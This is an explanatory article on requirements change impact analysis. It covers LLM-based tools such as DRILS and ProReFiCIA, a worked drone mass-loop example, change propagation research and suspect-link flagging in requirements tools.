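First, Meta's Llama 3.1 replaces vague references in each requirement (such as "the system") with specific names and adds a few lines of background from the project's specification. DRILS then groups similar requirements. For each group, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 independently flag requirements as affected, using the typed relations as a guide. Each model gives a reason, the part of the text that should change and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Finally, one of Google's Gemini models acts as a judge and removes the requirements it classifies as false alarms.

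Together, the two lists contained 91% of the affected requirements, but only about a fifth of their entries were correct. The judge raised precision to 76.3%, with an average recall of 87.1%. When the researchers withheld the reasons, locations and confidence scores from the judge, recall fell to 71.6%.

Etezadi and colleagues tested DRILS on specifications for three car systems, from a university course that involved industrial partners. They also ran ProReFiCIA on the same changes.

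| System | Requirements | Changes | ProReFiCIA recall | DRILS recall | ProReFiCIA precision | DRILS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking assistance | 67 | 10 | 83.3% | 91.6% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Traffic-jam assistance | 31 | 9 | 85.0% | 83.3% | 48.8% | 86.2% |
| Adaptive headlights | 40 | 12 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 30.7% | 77.8% |

DRILS was clearly more precise, with a statistically significant difference for all three systems, but the differences in recall were not significant. ProReFiCIA's recall was almost the same here as on the satellite system, which is some evidence that the earlier result was not specific to one project.

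Part of DRILS's advantage may come from newer models. ProReFiCIA used only GPT-4o as its main model, while DRILS also used Claude and Gemini. Within DRILS, Claude's lists were better than GPT-4o's in almost every comparison. Running both tools on the same models would be a fairer test of the design.

Removing the typed relations lowered DRILS's average recall from 87.1% to 81.2%. The reported percentages imply 71 affected requirements across the three systems, so the relations helped DRILS find about four more of them. But earlier researchers had extracted and checked these relations by hand, so a project with incomplete records would probably benefit less.

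These lists are also very short. DRILS left an engineer with two or three requirements to review per change, compared with four or five for ProReFiCIA. That hardly matters when the whole list has 31 requirements, which the engineer could read in a few minutes. The time saved would be valuable in a program with thousands of requirements, but neither tool has been tested on that many.

Two of the researchers wrote the changes and decided which requirements they affected. Nobody made the changes, so there was no actual impact set in the strict sense, and the scores measure agreement with the researchers' judgment. The researchers counted a requirement as affected if someone would need to update or rewrite it. By that definition, D6 might not count, because its wording can stay the same. The drone's links would then have perfect recall even though the blood could still get warm.

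### Engineers without a tool

Whether 87% recall is good depends on how well engineers do without a tool. The papers on both tools describe manual analysis as slow and prone to error, but they compare the tools only with other automatic methods, not with engineers analyzing the same changes.

According to a figure cited by Wei and colleagues, nearly 65% of practitioners consider managing requirements changes a significant challenge. This suggests that the work is hard, but it doesn't measure how often engineers get it wrong. The preparation of the DRILS data suggests that careful people disagree about impact. The two researchers first listed the affected requirements independently, then needed several rounds of discussion to agree, even though they were working with at most 67 requirements at a time and one of them had analyzed the documents before. The paper doesn't report how much their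 initial lists differed.

An engineer who has spent years on a project may know about dependencies that appear in no document, and could do better than either tool. The same engineer may also miss dependencies when tired or new to a subsystem. On this evidence, it would be premature to replace the engineer's own search with a tool, but it makes sense to use one to check for requirements the engineer missed.

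### Recall over several levels

Both tools searched a single list for each change. In a large program, different teams and suppliers often keep their own lists, and a change has to pass from one to the next. Suppose each team uses a tool with 85.7% recall and tells the team below only about the requirements it found. After three levels, the share of affected requirements that anyone has found is:

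```
0.857 × 0.857 × 0.857 ≈ 0.63
```

Of every 100 third-level requirements that should change, 37 would still reflect the old need. With 95.8% recall at each level, recall after three levels is 88%, so raising recall by ten points at each level raises it by 25 points at the third.

This calculation assumes that misses at different levels are independent, which is doubtful. A model that can't interpret an EMC guideline may miss the effects of that change at every level, but find those of an easier change at every level. Overall recall would then be higher than 63%, with the misses concentrated in a few changes. A requirement can also have several parents, and finding any one of them may lead to the requirement. Searching all the lists at once would avoid the compounding if the suppliers agreed to share them, but the tool would still have to recognize effects several steps removed from the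 original change.

### Misses and false alarms

Both tools favor recall, on the reasoning that a missed requirement is worse than some extra reviewing. This is surely right, but the evaluations give the amount of reviewing only as a share of the list and don't estimate how much harm a missed requirement does.

In the satellite results, ProReFiCIA with background knowledge found 30 of the 33 affected requirements and raised 35 false alarms. Asking GPT-4o about one requirement at a time found all 33 but raised 252 false alarms. Finding three more requirements therefore added 217 false alarms, or about 72 per requirement. If an engineer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each additional requirement found takes about six hours of work.

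If the team missed D6, it could easily lose more than six hours, because it might have to rebuild the box and repeat the cold test. If nobody noticed in time, a clinic could receive blood that was no longer safe to use. For a safety-critical system with 192 requirements, asking about them one at a time looks like the better choice, although Etezadi and colleagues recommend against it.

The method scales badly, however. It wrongly flagged about 12% of the unaffected requirements, compared with 1.4% for ProReFiCIA without background knowledge. At those rates, a change to a system with 10,000 requirements would produce about 1,200 false alarms with this method, which would take 100 hours to check, and about 140 with ProReFiCIA, which would take 12 hours. Engineers who receive 1,200 flags for every change are also likely to start dismissing them unread, and would then miss affected requirements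 that the method had found.

Engineers can rule out a false alarm by checking the flagged requirement, but nothing prompts them to check one that was missed. Spot checks are a poor remedy because misses are so rare. Over the 11 satellite changes, ProReFiCIA without background knowledge left about 2,050 requirements unflagged, counting each requirement once per change, and five of these were affected. An engineer reading them at random would have to read about 400 to find an affected one. Searching the recorded rationales for the old figure would be quicker. If the rationale for D6 had said that the insulation was designed for a 30 km flight, a search for "30 km" would find D6.

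## Change propagation through a design

The drone's recorded links do not show another effect besides D6. The analysis for 50 km put the take-off mass at 22 kg, but a drone of that mass needs a larger battery than the analysis allowed for, which makes the drone heavier still. No trace link runs from the take-off mass back to the battery, because the engineers worked out the mass from the battery and not the other way round.

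Change propagation occurs when a change in one part of a design forces changes in others. Trace links record how engineers derived one requirement from another, whereas propagation depends on how the parts affect each other. Two parts may be bolted together or share limited space, a power supply or a mass budget. One may also send the other heat, fuel or data. *Multilayer Network Modeling of Change Propagation for Engineering Change Management* (Pasqual, 2010) gives the example of an Earth-observing satellite. Raising its orbit may require a wider aperture to keep the same resolution, which may in turn require a longer focal length or smaller pixels. An engineer reading the pixel size requirement would have little reason to think of the orbit.

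### The drone's mass loop

The original drone uses 15 Wh per km at a mass of 18 kg. If energy use rises in proportion to mass, which is roughly right for a winged aircraft, each kilogram requires 15/18 Wh per km. The new range is 120 km, the battery still stores 180 Wh per kg, and the airframe and payload together weigh 12 kg.

```
battery mass  = 120 × (15/18) × take-off mass / 180
              = 5/9 × take-off mass

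take-off mass = 12 kg + battery mass
```

The battery mass and the take-off mass depend on each other. An engineer can start from the old take-off mass, calculate the battery mass, add up the new take-off mass and repeat.

| Pass | Take-off mass assumed | Battery needed | New take-off mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 kg | 10 kg | 22 kg |
| 2 | 22 kg | 12.2 kg | 24.2 kg |
| 3 | 24.2 kg | 13.5 kg | 25.5 kg |
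| 4 | 25.5 kg | 14.1 kg | 26.1 kg |
| Settled | 27 kg | 15 kg | 27 kg |

The first pass leaves the drone 3 kg under the aviation authority's 25 kg limit, but the third pass puts it over. An engineer who stopped after the first pass would report that the design complies, and the change control board would be approving a drone that can't legally fly.

Each pass adds 5/9 as much mass as the one before, so the total levels off. That fraction is the range divided by 216 km. At the original range of 72 km it was one third, which gives the original 18 kg. At a range of 216 km, needed to serve clinics 90 km away, the fraction would be 1. Every kilogram of battery would then need another kilogram of battery to carry it, so the drone could never be light enough to fly that far.

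The loop also magnifies any other added weight. Once the battery has grown to match, an extra kilogram raises take-off mass by 1.5 kg on the 30 km drone and by 2.25 kg on the 50 km drone. If the thicker insulation that D6 calls for weighs 1 kg, the 50 km drone's take-off mass rises from 27 kg to 29.25 kg. The requirement that the links missed therefore affects the battery and motors as well as the blood.

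### Margins

The launch rail can bear 30 kg, so it needs no change even at 27 kg. Engineers call such spare capacity a margin. *Tolerance Margins as Constraining Factors of Changes in Complex Products* (Ariyo, Eckert and Clarkson, 2004) defines a margin as the total amount a design parameter can vary without harming the component's operation or structure, after setting aside the necessary safety factor. A margin differs from a manufacturing tolerance, which allows for small differences between copies of the same part.

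A change stops spreading when it reaches a part with enough margin. The original drone had a margin of 7 kg under the authority's limit, which would have been enough for clinics up to 46 km away. It is not enough for clinics 50 km away, so the change spreads to something else, such as the airframe, the payload or the need itself.

Ariyo and colleagues sort parts by what they do with the changes that reach them:

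- Absorbers take in more changes than they cause. The launch rail is one, because the drone has gained 9 kg and nothing else has to change on the rail's account.
- Carriers pass on about as many changes as they receive.
- Multipliers cause more changes than they receive. The drone's battery behaves like one, since a new range changes its mass, which then affects the motors, the airframe and the battery itself.

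Pasqual adds constants, which neither receive changes from other parts nor pass any on.

The same part can play several of these roles, depending on the change. Ariyo and colleagues describe a car that needs a larger alternator to supply more electrical equipment. The new alternator absorbs the electrical change, but it also carries a change in size to the parts around it and multiplies vibration problems because its support has to be modified.

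A part's role can also change over time. Slides from IRT SystemX (2015), a French research institute, show a margin shrinking from one design to the next until the last change pushes the design "over the edge". The launch rail had 12 kg to spare with the original drone, but has only 0.75 kg with the 50 km drone and heavier insulation. If the health service then asks for a 1 kg camera, the take-off mass rises to 31.5 kg and the project needs a new rail. People will probably blame the camera, although the longer range used up most of the margin.

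Ariyo and colleagues use the term "margin erosion" for using up a single margin in this way. They also describe chained dependencies, where a change stays within one margin but exceeds another. For example, a car's chassis might be strong enough for an extra load but vibrate too much when carrying it. They use "cliff-edge effects" for cases where several changes each take a little from different margins and cause trouble only in combination. A team that checks its own change may therefore correctly find it harmless but miss a problem with the car as a whole.

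Insufficient margin is one reason that changes spread. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on cases at an aerospace company and a car company, lists two others: changes that run into design constraints, and shortcomings in the tools and processes that engineers use to handle changes. Better margins would do little about the shortcomings in tools and processes.

Margins also cost money and, on an aircraft, add weight. A project can't give every part plenty of spare strength and space, so it helps to put the margins where engineers expect changes. They also need to record how much is left. Otherwise two teams can each plan to use the same 3 kg of spare capacity on the launch rail.

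### The Change Prediction Method

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to trace how a change propagates through the drone. A helicopter has far more parts, and nobody has an equation for how a change to the gearbox affects the cabin. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (Clarkson, Simons and Eckert, 2001) proposed using engineers' estimates instead, an approach that became known as the Change Prediction Method.

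*Engineering Change Modelling Using a Function-Behaviour-Structure Scheme* (Hamraz, 2013) explains change propagation using a hairdryer as an example. Engineers divide the product into components: the motor, fan, heating unit, casing, power supply and control unit. They then list the components as both the rows and columns of a table, called a design structure matrix, and mark every pair in which a change to one component could directly affect the other.

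Next, the engineers replace each mark with two numbers between 0 and 1, based on past changes and their own experience. The direct likelihood is the proportion of changes to the first component that cause a change in the second. If half of the changes to the motor require a change to the casing, the likelihood is 0.5. The direct impact is the average share of the second component's original design work that the engineers would have to redo. An impact of 1 means redesigning it from scratch.

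A computer then combines the direct and indirect paths between each pair. Suppose 30% of changes to the drone's battery directly require a change to the motors, perhaps because the voltage is different. Half of battery changes require a change to the airframe, and 60% of airframe changes require a change to the motors.

```
direct path:         0.3
indirect path:       0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
neither path:        (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49
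at least one path:   1 − 0.49 = 0.51
```

A battery change therefore has a 51% chance of affecting the motors, whereas an engineer who considers only the direct path would estimate 30%. Adding the probabilities of the two paths would give 60%, but this double-counts the 9% of cases in which both paths carry the change.

The 51% is correct only if the two paths are independent, and they may not be. Perhaps large changes to the battery affect the motors by both paths and small changes by neither. If the paths always carried the same changes, the combined likelihood would be only 30%. If they never carried the same change, it would be 60%.

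The method also estimates the work involved as a risk, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. Suppose 20% of the motors' design work must be redone when the battery affects them directly, and 50% when a change to the airframe affects them. The direct risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the indirect risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Hamraz describes the combined risk as the sum of the two, which is 0.21 here. On average, a change to the battery would require redoing about a fifth of the motors' design work.

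This part of the calculation is less secure. A simple sum counts the rework twice when both paths carry the change. Lemmens (2007), in *Modelling and Analysis of Engineering Changes in Complex Systems*, also complains that the method's developers gave no mathematical basis for combining risks and mentioned only that it involved some assumptions. The results are probably better for ranking components than for estimating hours of work.

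The method ignores any path that returns to a component it has already passed through. This stops the calculation from looping endlessly, but it also leaves out the drone's mass loop. An engineer could use the method to predict that a longer range will probably affect the battery, airframe and motors. The engineer would still have to calculate the mass to find that it settles at 27 kg and exceeds the limit, because the method estimates only how likely a change is to spread and how much work it causes.

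Lemmens reports a recommended maximum of 50 components, with paths of no more than three or four steps. Fifty components form 2,450 ordered pairs, and engineers must make two estimates for each pair they mark. They can model a larger product by treating whole subsystems as components, but the model then omits what happens inside each subsystem. A later version simulates a change many times, deciding at random at each step whether it spreads further. It also accounts for how much the experts disagreed about each estimate. Lemmens says it is about as accurate as the original calculation, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either matches real changes.

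### Tests on helicopters

Clarkson, Simons and Eckert based the method on a case study at GKN Westland Helicopters, a British manufacturer. A helicopter is a demanding test of the method. According to the University of Cambridge's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*, its systems affect each other through balance and vibration, and designers keep the weight as low as possible. This usually leaves less margin to absorb changes. In the worst case, such as a change to the rotor, much of the aircraft may need redesigning.

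Westland intended the EH101, which has both civil and military versions, to serve many customers with one airframe and one set of core systems. But a fully modular design would have cost too much, according to the University of Cambridge, so each new version still took considerable development work. Westland often needed fewer than 30 identical subsystems, so it had few aircraft over which to spread the cost of a redesign. Pasqual cites a cost of up to $80,000 for a single change to a helicopter.

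Pasqual credits the method with "notable success" in predicting how changes spread in a few real cases at Westland. Hamraz mentions later applications to a railway valve, a diesel engine and an injector, and calls the results promising. These results are encouraging, but there are too few cases to estimate recall or precision.

The Westland cases may also have been an easy test. The likelihoods come partly from past changes, so a model built with Westland's engineers would already reflect their experience of similar cases. A stricter test would fix all the estimates in advance, then compare the predictions for new changes with the actual impact sets. It would also compare the method's predictions with those of experienced engineers working without it. If the engineers did equally well, the method would mainly be useful to newcomers.

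### The records of a sensor program

Researchers rarely have enough data for such comparisons. Companies seldom return to their change records after a project ends, and Pasqual says this is partly because they fear embarrassment. *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (Giffin et al., 2009) is an exception, covering 41,500 change requests from eight years of work on a complex sensor system that combined existing hardware with new software.

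The researchers linked related requests. A request that led to another was its parent, and requests with the same parent were siblings. They assigned the requests to 46 areas of the system to see where each change began and where it spread. They also broke the networks of linked requests into patterns of one, two or three requests and counted how often each pattern occurred. Some patterns were much more common than others.

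The program carried out 48.2% of the proposed changes. A board may reject a sound change because it would spread too far, or because another request solves the same problem more cheaply. Giffin (2007) notes in *Change propagation in large technical systems*, an earlier thesis on the same program, that some of the requests weren't technical. A count of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much of the system engineers redesigned.

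To identify absorbers and multipliers, Giffin and colleagues used a change propagation index. It compares the changes that an area passed on to others with those that it received:

```
index = (passed on − received) / (passed on + received)
```

The index runs from −1 for an area that only receives changes to +1 for one that only causes them, and a perfect carrier scores 0. An area that received 10 changes and passed on 30 scores 20/40, or +0.5. Giffin and colleagues sensibly suggest that managers pay particular attention to multipliers, but managers should also look at the counts. An area that received one change and passed on three also scores +0.5, and a single extra request could alter the second area's score considerably.

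Pasqual used the same records to examine how far changes spread. The chains always ended within five generations, counting from the first change to its children, their children and so on, and few went beyond four. Even a short chain can contain many changes if each parent has several children.

Pasqual also compared each parent and child with a map of the system's interfaces. The two were often in areas with no direct interface between them, though never more than three interfaces apart. Pasqual takes this to confirm that changes can spread indirectly, but the map may also have left out some real connections. Either way, an engineer who checked only the neighbouring areas on the map would have missed some of the effects.

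Earlier researchers had described three ways changes can spread. In Hamraz's summary, a ripple dies down steadily, a blossom grows at first but ends in time, and an avalanche keeps growing beyond what the schedule allows. The drone's mass loop resembles a ripple at 120 km, because each addition is smaller than the last, and would become an avalanche at 216 km.

Giffin and colleagues found ripples in the sensor program, but activity peaked late instead of early. The late peak came from rework that engineers found necessary when they integrated the subsystems and tested how they functioned. The drone's engineers would probably discover the problem with D6 at the same stage.

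### One program's evidence

The sensor program's records cover 41,500 change requests, so the common patterns in them are unlikely to be due to chance. The records can show which areas passed on changes, when activity peaked and how many generations followed a first change. They can't show how often changes spread unnoticed, because there is no request for a part that should have changed but didn't, or for a problem that two engineers solved informally. Some chains may have ended after five generations because the design absorbed the change, and others because a board refused the next request or nobody connected it to the earlier ones.

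The index also describes what an area did over eight years, under that program's managers and with the margins it had. An area that scored as an absorber may have little margin left by the end, so using its score to predict how it will respond to the next change could give the opposite of the right answer.

Pasqual applies the same index to individual engineers, whose results corresponded to their roles in the organization. Pasqual treats this as information about performance, but an engineer who works on the power supply will pass on more changes than one who works on the paint, regardless of skill. Comparing engineers in the same area would be fairer.

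Other programs may behave differently. New software has no mass, so a software-heavy sensor system will have fewer loops like the drone's than an aircraft has. Pasqual's work doesn't settle the question because it uses the same program. Lemmens describes a 1999 investigation by Hsu of three US military aircraft programs, which found that engineering changes "seldom led to additional, unanticipated" ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the concern about propagation, because those programs may have had many knock-on changes that their engineers foresaw. Hsu also looked only at changes that fundamentally altered a product's form, fit or function, and these probably received more scrutiny than most.

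### Later verdicts on prediction

The Change Prediction Method has many successors and competitors. *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design* (Brahma and Wynn, 2023) builds on two earlier lists, one of 23 models and the other of 54 methods. It still describes propagation as difficult to predict, especially when a design has many tightly connected parts and knowledge of it is spread among specialists or companies. Large programs most need predictions under these same conditions.

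More detailed methods don't necessarily solve this. C-FAR, one technique that Hamraz reviews, models each component's attributes, such as length or material, but takes so much effort that it suits only small or fairly simple products. Another searches past changes for patterns, so it can't help with an unusual change. This is a serious drawback when a stakeholder need changes, because the project may never have had a similar change.

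Simpler methods are easier to use but no easier to validate. *Heuristics for change prediction* proposes shortcuts based on the network of connections between components and checks them against the Change Prediction Method and models of real products. Shortcuts that agree with the method can save engineers time, but they will also share its mistakes.

A model may also leave out an important component. In *Defining system boundaries in change propagation analysis*, Koh, Caldwell and Clarkson warn that a change can spread out of the modelled system and return through components outside it. In their diesel engine case, models of single sub-assemblies still gave results that correlated strongly with those for the whole engine. So a partial model can be useful, as long as it doesn't leave out something like the drone's cold box.

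For these reasons, engineers probably do best to use the predictions to rank what to check first. *Prioritising engineering change propagation risk estimates* takes this approach because checking every parameter that a change might affect is impractical. In its diesel engine example, the components likely to cause the most redesign aren't always the ones to examine first. Lemmens adds that the risk percentages can be hard to interpret and don't explain unexpected results. An engineer who sees a high risk for the launch rail still has to find out whether the problem is its strength, its length or something else.

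Some uncertainty would remain even with better data, because propagation also depends on the engineers' decisions. Brahma and Wynn include the design team's choices among the influences on propagation, along with margins, the size of the change and whether parts of the design are already frozen. If the drone's engineers respond to the 27 kg result by making the airframe lighter, the change will spread to its structure and materials. If they instead choose a battery that stores more energy per kilogram, the change will spread to the charger and the supplier's contract.

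## Suspect links

If the drone's engineers choose a battery that stores more energy per kilogram, the charger's designer needs to know. Requirements tools help by marking an item's trace links as suspect when someone edits the item. The people responsible for the linked items then check whether those items are still right.

Engineers carry out an impact analysis before anyone approves a change. Suspect links usually appear later, once someone has edited the text, so they are more useful for tracking outstanding work than for predicting the effects of a change. Each link stays suspect until a person deals with it.

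### From an edit to a flag

The process usually begins when an engineer confirms a link, for example by agreeing that a range of 72 km (S1) meets the need to reach clinics 30 km away (N1). The tool stores that judgment with the versions of the two texts. When someone changes N1 to 50 km, the tool compares the new text with the stored version and marks the link suspect. The owner of S1 then reads both texts and either clears the flag, if S1 is still right, or edits S1 and confirms the link again.

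IBM has used two versions of this process in DOORS Next, a requirements tool. The older version relied on suspicion profiles, which could specify the type of link, the type of item and the attribute to watch. The tool flagged a link only if a change matched the profile. *System and Method for Managing Traceability Suspicion with Suspect Profiles*, an IBM patent by Baumbach, Danford and colleagues (2017), explains that without a filter, minor changes could also raise flags. For instance, a profile could cover the wording of a project's needs but not their priority.

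Profiles were easy to set up wrongly. If a user hadn't selected one, the suspicion column stayed empty whatever had changed, according to *Why is suspicion flag not displayed after I modified the source artifact*, a thread on IBM's user forum. In *Why aren't requirements flagged as suspect links show up if they are*, Mary reported that DOORS Next flagged a parent when its child changed, but not a child when its parent changed, and that the profile offered no way to watch "parent of" links. Nobody answered her, so she may have missed a setting, although a user of an earlier version couldn't find the option either. If she was right, this problem was more serious, because changing a need would not have flagged anything below it on links of that type.

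Link validity replaced the profiles in DOORS Next. Clemm (2021), in *Suspect links for DOORS 7*, explains that the status of a link depends on the content at both ends. Users can declare a link valid or invalid, and it is suspect if they have done neither. In effect, the tool looks up a combination of two texts and a link type:

```
N1 "30 km" + link + S1 "72 km"    valid: an engineer confirmed it
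N1 "50 km" + link + S1 "72 km"    suspect: nobody has judged this pair
N1 "50 km" + link + S1 "120 km"   suspect, until someone confirms it
```

If the health service goes back to 30 km and the engineers restore the 72 km range, the tool reuses the old "valid" status, so nobody has to repeat the review.

According to IBM's *Link validity*, since version 7.0.3 a link turns suspect only if someone changes an attribute that the project has marked as affecting validity. A change at either end is enough, so if S1's owner reduces the range to save weight, the link up to N1 turns suspect. Jama Software's *Clear suspect links* and PTC's *Managing Suspect Trace Relationships* instead describe flags that run from upstream items to downstream ones. These flags work better when a need changes than when engineers discover a problem late. If the battery engineers find that they can't fit enough energy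 into the drone, a downstream flag warns the teams below them but not the people who set the range.

In a worked example from IBM, one edit to a stakeholder requirement leads engineers to make six judgments about links. A system requirement elaborates two stakeholder requirements, and two test cases check it. Someone edits one of the stakeholder requirements, and an engineer decides that the system requirement no longer matches it. Correcting the system requirement makes all four of its links suspect, including the link to the unchanged stakeholder requirement. One of the tests also needs correcting, which requires another check.

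IBM's tool also gives each item a summary status, but a requirement's summary excludes its links to tests. In the example, the system requirement's summary returns to "valid" while both tests still need review. A manager who looked only at the requirements could conclude too early that the work was finished.

### The drone's flags

Suppose the drone project uses link validity and every owner responds correctly. Its six recorded links turn suspect in this order:

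| Edit | Links that turn suspect next | What the owner of the lower item does |
|---|---|---|
| N1 from 30 km to 50 km | N1–S1 | Raises the range to 120 km |
| S1 to 120 km | S1–D1 | Raises the battery energy to 1,800 Wh |
| D1 to 1,800 Wh | D1–D2 | Raises the battery mass to 10 kg |
| D2 to 10 kg | D2–D3 | Raises the take-off mass to 22 kg |
| D3 to 22 kg | D3–D4 and D3–D5 | Raises the motor thrust, but leaves the launch rail alone |

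Editing N1 flags only its link to S1. The owner of D1 gets a flag only when S1's owner edits S1, and so on down the chain.

Now suppose S1's owner wrongly assumes that the drone can recharge at the clinics, which would make the existing 72 km range enough. The owner marks the link valid and leaves S1 unchanged. The tool flags nothing further down because no other text has changed, so all six links are marked valid even though the drone can't get back from the farthest clinic.

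D6, the requirement to keep the blood cold, never gets a flag in either case, because it has no link to N1.

The flags also don't cover the mass loop, in which a heavier drone needs a larger battery. The engineers could record that D1 depends on the take-off mass, so that editing D3 would flag D1 and lead to edits to D2 and D3 again. But they would need eight passes, each with three links to review, to get within 100 g of the final 27 kg. An engineer who noticed the same flag returning would do better to solve the equation for the mass directly.

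### One step at a time or all the way down

A tool could instead flag everything downstream as soon as N1 changed. The drone's engineers would get the same six flags as in the table, but all at once, and a mistake by S1's owner couldn't prevent the other flags from being raised.

Flagging everything below a changed need can raise too many flags in a large program. Suppose a need has five children, each child has five of its own, and each of those has five more. Flagging all the requirements at once raises 155 flags. If only one in five flagged requirements has to change, flagging one step at a time raises 15. The stepwise method depends on correct decisions near the top, though. If the owner of the one affected child clears its flag by mistake, none of the 30 requirements below it gets a flag.

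Flagging one step at a time is also slow. If each owner takes a week to respond, the team responsible for battery mass gets its flag after two weeks and the motor team after four. Someone could order a batch of 6 kg batteries in the meantime. But an immediate flag would not help the motor team much, because it can't calculate the new thrust until it knows the new take-off mass.

*The impact of a change is assessed* (Dick, 2010) describes a version that starts from the dependent item. The tool follows "satisfaction" links from one requirement to everything they connect to and highlights whatever has changed since the last assessment. The owner of D2 could look up the chain and see that N1 had changed, even though S1 and D1 had not. This would expose the mistake about recharging if D2's owner thought to look.

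For hardware, it is probably best for the tool to both flag direct links as tasks and notify everyone further down that a need above them is under review. The buyer could then hold the battery order, and the motor team could wait for a figure.

### Reading the flags

A suspect flag usually means that the text at one end of a link has changed since someone last confirmed the link. The dependent item may still be correct. The launch rail gets a flag when the take-off mass rises to 22 kg, but it can still bear 30 kg. In IBM's system, new links also start as suspect, so a flag may not indicate a change.

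Circumstances can also change without triggering a flag. A project could have approved the 72 km range because the clinics had electricity. If the clinics later lost power, the range would no longer be enough, but no flag would appear until someone edited one of the texts.

A cleared flag is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether its owner changed anything. IBM's *Suspect traceability in Quality Management artifacts* says that testers can remove the suspect status if the change was insignificant or if they have already adjusted the test, and Jama Software's guidance is similar. Clearing a flag meant even less under the old suspicion profiles. A forum contributor in Hotimsky (2015), *What's the recommended approach to setting Suspicion Profiles Crossing RDNG PAs?*, described it as saying "let's ignore these changes".

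IBM's newer link statuses are an improvement because "valid" applies to two particular texts, and "invalid" lets an engineer record a problem before anyone has time to fix it. But IBM warns that the status doesn't indicate whether the link should exist or is of the right type. It also doesn't show how carefully anyone compared the texts. An administrator can set IBM's test tool to mark a test case's links to requirements as valid whenever reviewers approve it. This is reasonable if the reviewers compared the test with the requirement, but they may only have checked that the test's instructions were clear.

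### Trivial edits and too many flags

Correcting a spelling mistake in N1 raises the same flag as changing its distance from 30 km to 50 km. IBM and Jama Software let administrators choose which fields trigger flags, so they can exclude changes to an item's priority, for example. This doesn't help when the spelling mistake and the distance are in the same field.

A project could give the distance its own field and flag only changes to that field. But then someone could change "deliver blood" to "deliver and collect blood" without raising a flag, although the drone might now need a larger box. Filtering by field always reduces the number of flags at the risk of missing changes like this, so the safest fields to exclude are those that nobody uses to make design decisions.

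A tool may also fail to flag a change that matters. According to the online help for RequisitePro, an older IBM tool, changes to linked objects in a requirement's text would make its trace links suspect. IBM's defect report *PK22194* found that they didn't, and IBM corrected the help in response. If N1 had referred to a linked Word file listing the clinics, someone could have added a clinic 50 km away without raising any flag.

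Even a good filter won't help a project that turns on flagging late. When an administrator first enables link validity, existing links generally show as suspect because nobody has judged them. At five minutes each, 10,000 links would take more than 800 hours to review. Marking them all valid without review would record thousands of judgments that nobody made. It is better to enable flagging at the start, while there are few links. A project that enables it late could review its safety-critical links first and leave the others suspect for now.

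Language models might help by sorting flags so that engineers see the important ones first, but there seems to be little published work on this. The closest is *TVR* (2025), which uses a language model to check existing links between stakeholder requirements and system requirements in the car industry, and to recover missing ones. Checking whether a link is correct is slightly different from judging whether an edit matters. To sort flags, a model would need to compare the old and new texts, and the main test would be how many real problems it dismissed. The impact-analysis tools that Etezadi and colleagues developed could also help, because engineers could start with the flagged requirements that the tools also list.

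*Req-Space* (2026) presents a tool that leaves the judgment to people but makes it easier. It shows reviewers the current and proposed wording with the changed words highlighted, alongside a graph of directly linked items that they can expand step by step. Reviewers can quickly see whether a flag came from a punctuation change or a change to a required distance. This seems a safer first step than letting a model clear flags, because the reviewer still sees every edit.

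### Flags cleared in bulk

People who receive too many flags may clear them without reading them, and the tools make this easy. IBM's test tool lets users mark several requirements "not suspect" at once. PTC's users can clear suspect traces individually or all at once.

Projects should allow reviewers to clear suspect flags in batches, which is sensible when, for example, a spelling correction has raised 40 of them. A project could require a written reason for each batch and the name of the person who cleared it. A reason such as "spelling only" is easy to check against the edit. If the reason is just "reviewed", someone should ask what the reviewer compared.

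A second engineer can also check a sample of the cleared flags. Suppose a team cleared 200 flags after a change, 20 of them wrongly. Checking 20 at random gives an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. Spot checks work much better here than on requirements that an impact analysis left out, because that list is far longer and mistakes in it are rarer. They would work less well if only one or two of the 200 flags had been wrongly cleared.

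There seem to be no published figures on how often engineers clear suspect flags wrongly, whether in bulk or one at a time. Without some idea of the error rate, a program can't know how far to trust its "valid" links. It could estimate its own rate by checking a sample of cleared links.

### Missing and outdated links

No setting can make a tool flag a link that doesn't exist, whether nobody created it, as with D6, or someone deleted it. Kozar (2012), in *How do Suspect Links and Suspicion profiles work?*, asked what happened when someone deleted a linked item, and the answer was that the suspicion disappeared along with the link. If the health service withdrew N2, the need to carry 2 kg, and an engineer deleted it, the payload requirement could stay in force without a flag. One contributor suggested keeping a one-sided link as suspect until someone had dealt with it. A check for orphans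 would also find the payload requirement if it had no other parent.

Some tools search for missing links. No Magic's *Suspect links* describes rules for a modelling tool that report unlinked requirements as well as changed ones. *AI Enhanced Requirements Traceability*, a NASA paper from 2025, uses a language model to suggest parent requirements. Experienced engineers rated 55% of the model's 178 suggestions as strong to moderate matches. The suggestions are useful if someone checks each one, but accepting them all would add about 80 weaker links, each of which could raise false flags later.

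Neither approach would necessarily help with D6, which may already have a parent in a rule on blood storage. *Req-Space* lets reviewers add items with no recorded path to the change, so a reviewer who thought of the blood could include D6, but the tool doesn't suggest such items itself.

Links can also become wrong over time. In *Event-based traceability for managing evolutionary change*, Cleland-Huang, Chang and Christensen (2003) attribute this to time pressure, which leads engineers to neglect links and affected items even when they have automated support. An outdated link can do more harm than no link if it sends an engineer to the wrong place. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites experiments by Mäder and Egyed in which developers with well-maintained links worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

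Software can repair some links automatically. One research tool, Trace Link Evolver, compares successive versions of a program and looks for familiar kinds of change, such as reorganized code. It then updates the links between the code and the requirements. Its developers tested it on projects that included 27 releases of Cassandra, a database system. The updated links were significantly more accurate than links generated from scratch by comparing texts.

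Updating a trace link is different from clearing its suspect flag. If programmers move the drone's battery monitoring to another file, Trace Link Evolver can update the link, but it can't determine whether the monitoring still suits a 50 km flight. The tool works on source code, where changes leave a detailed record, so it can't detect that an insulation drawing hasn't been updated for the new range.

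*ReqToCode* builds the identities of requirements into the code itself instead of using separate links. This should make it easy to detect code that refers to a deleted requirement. But N1 keeps the same identity when its distance changes, so the identity alone wouldn't show that the code was out of date.

### Links between companies

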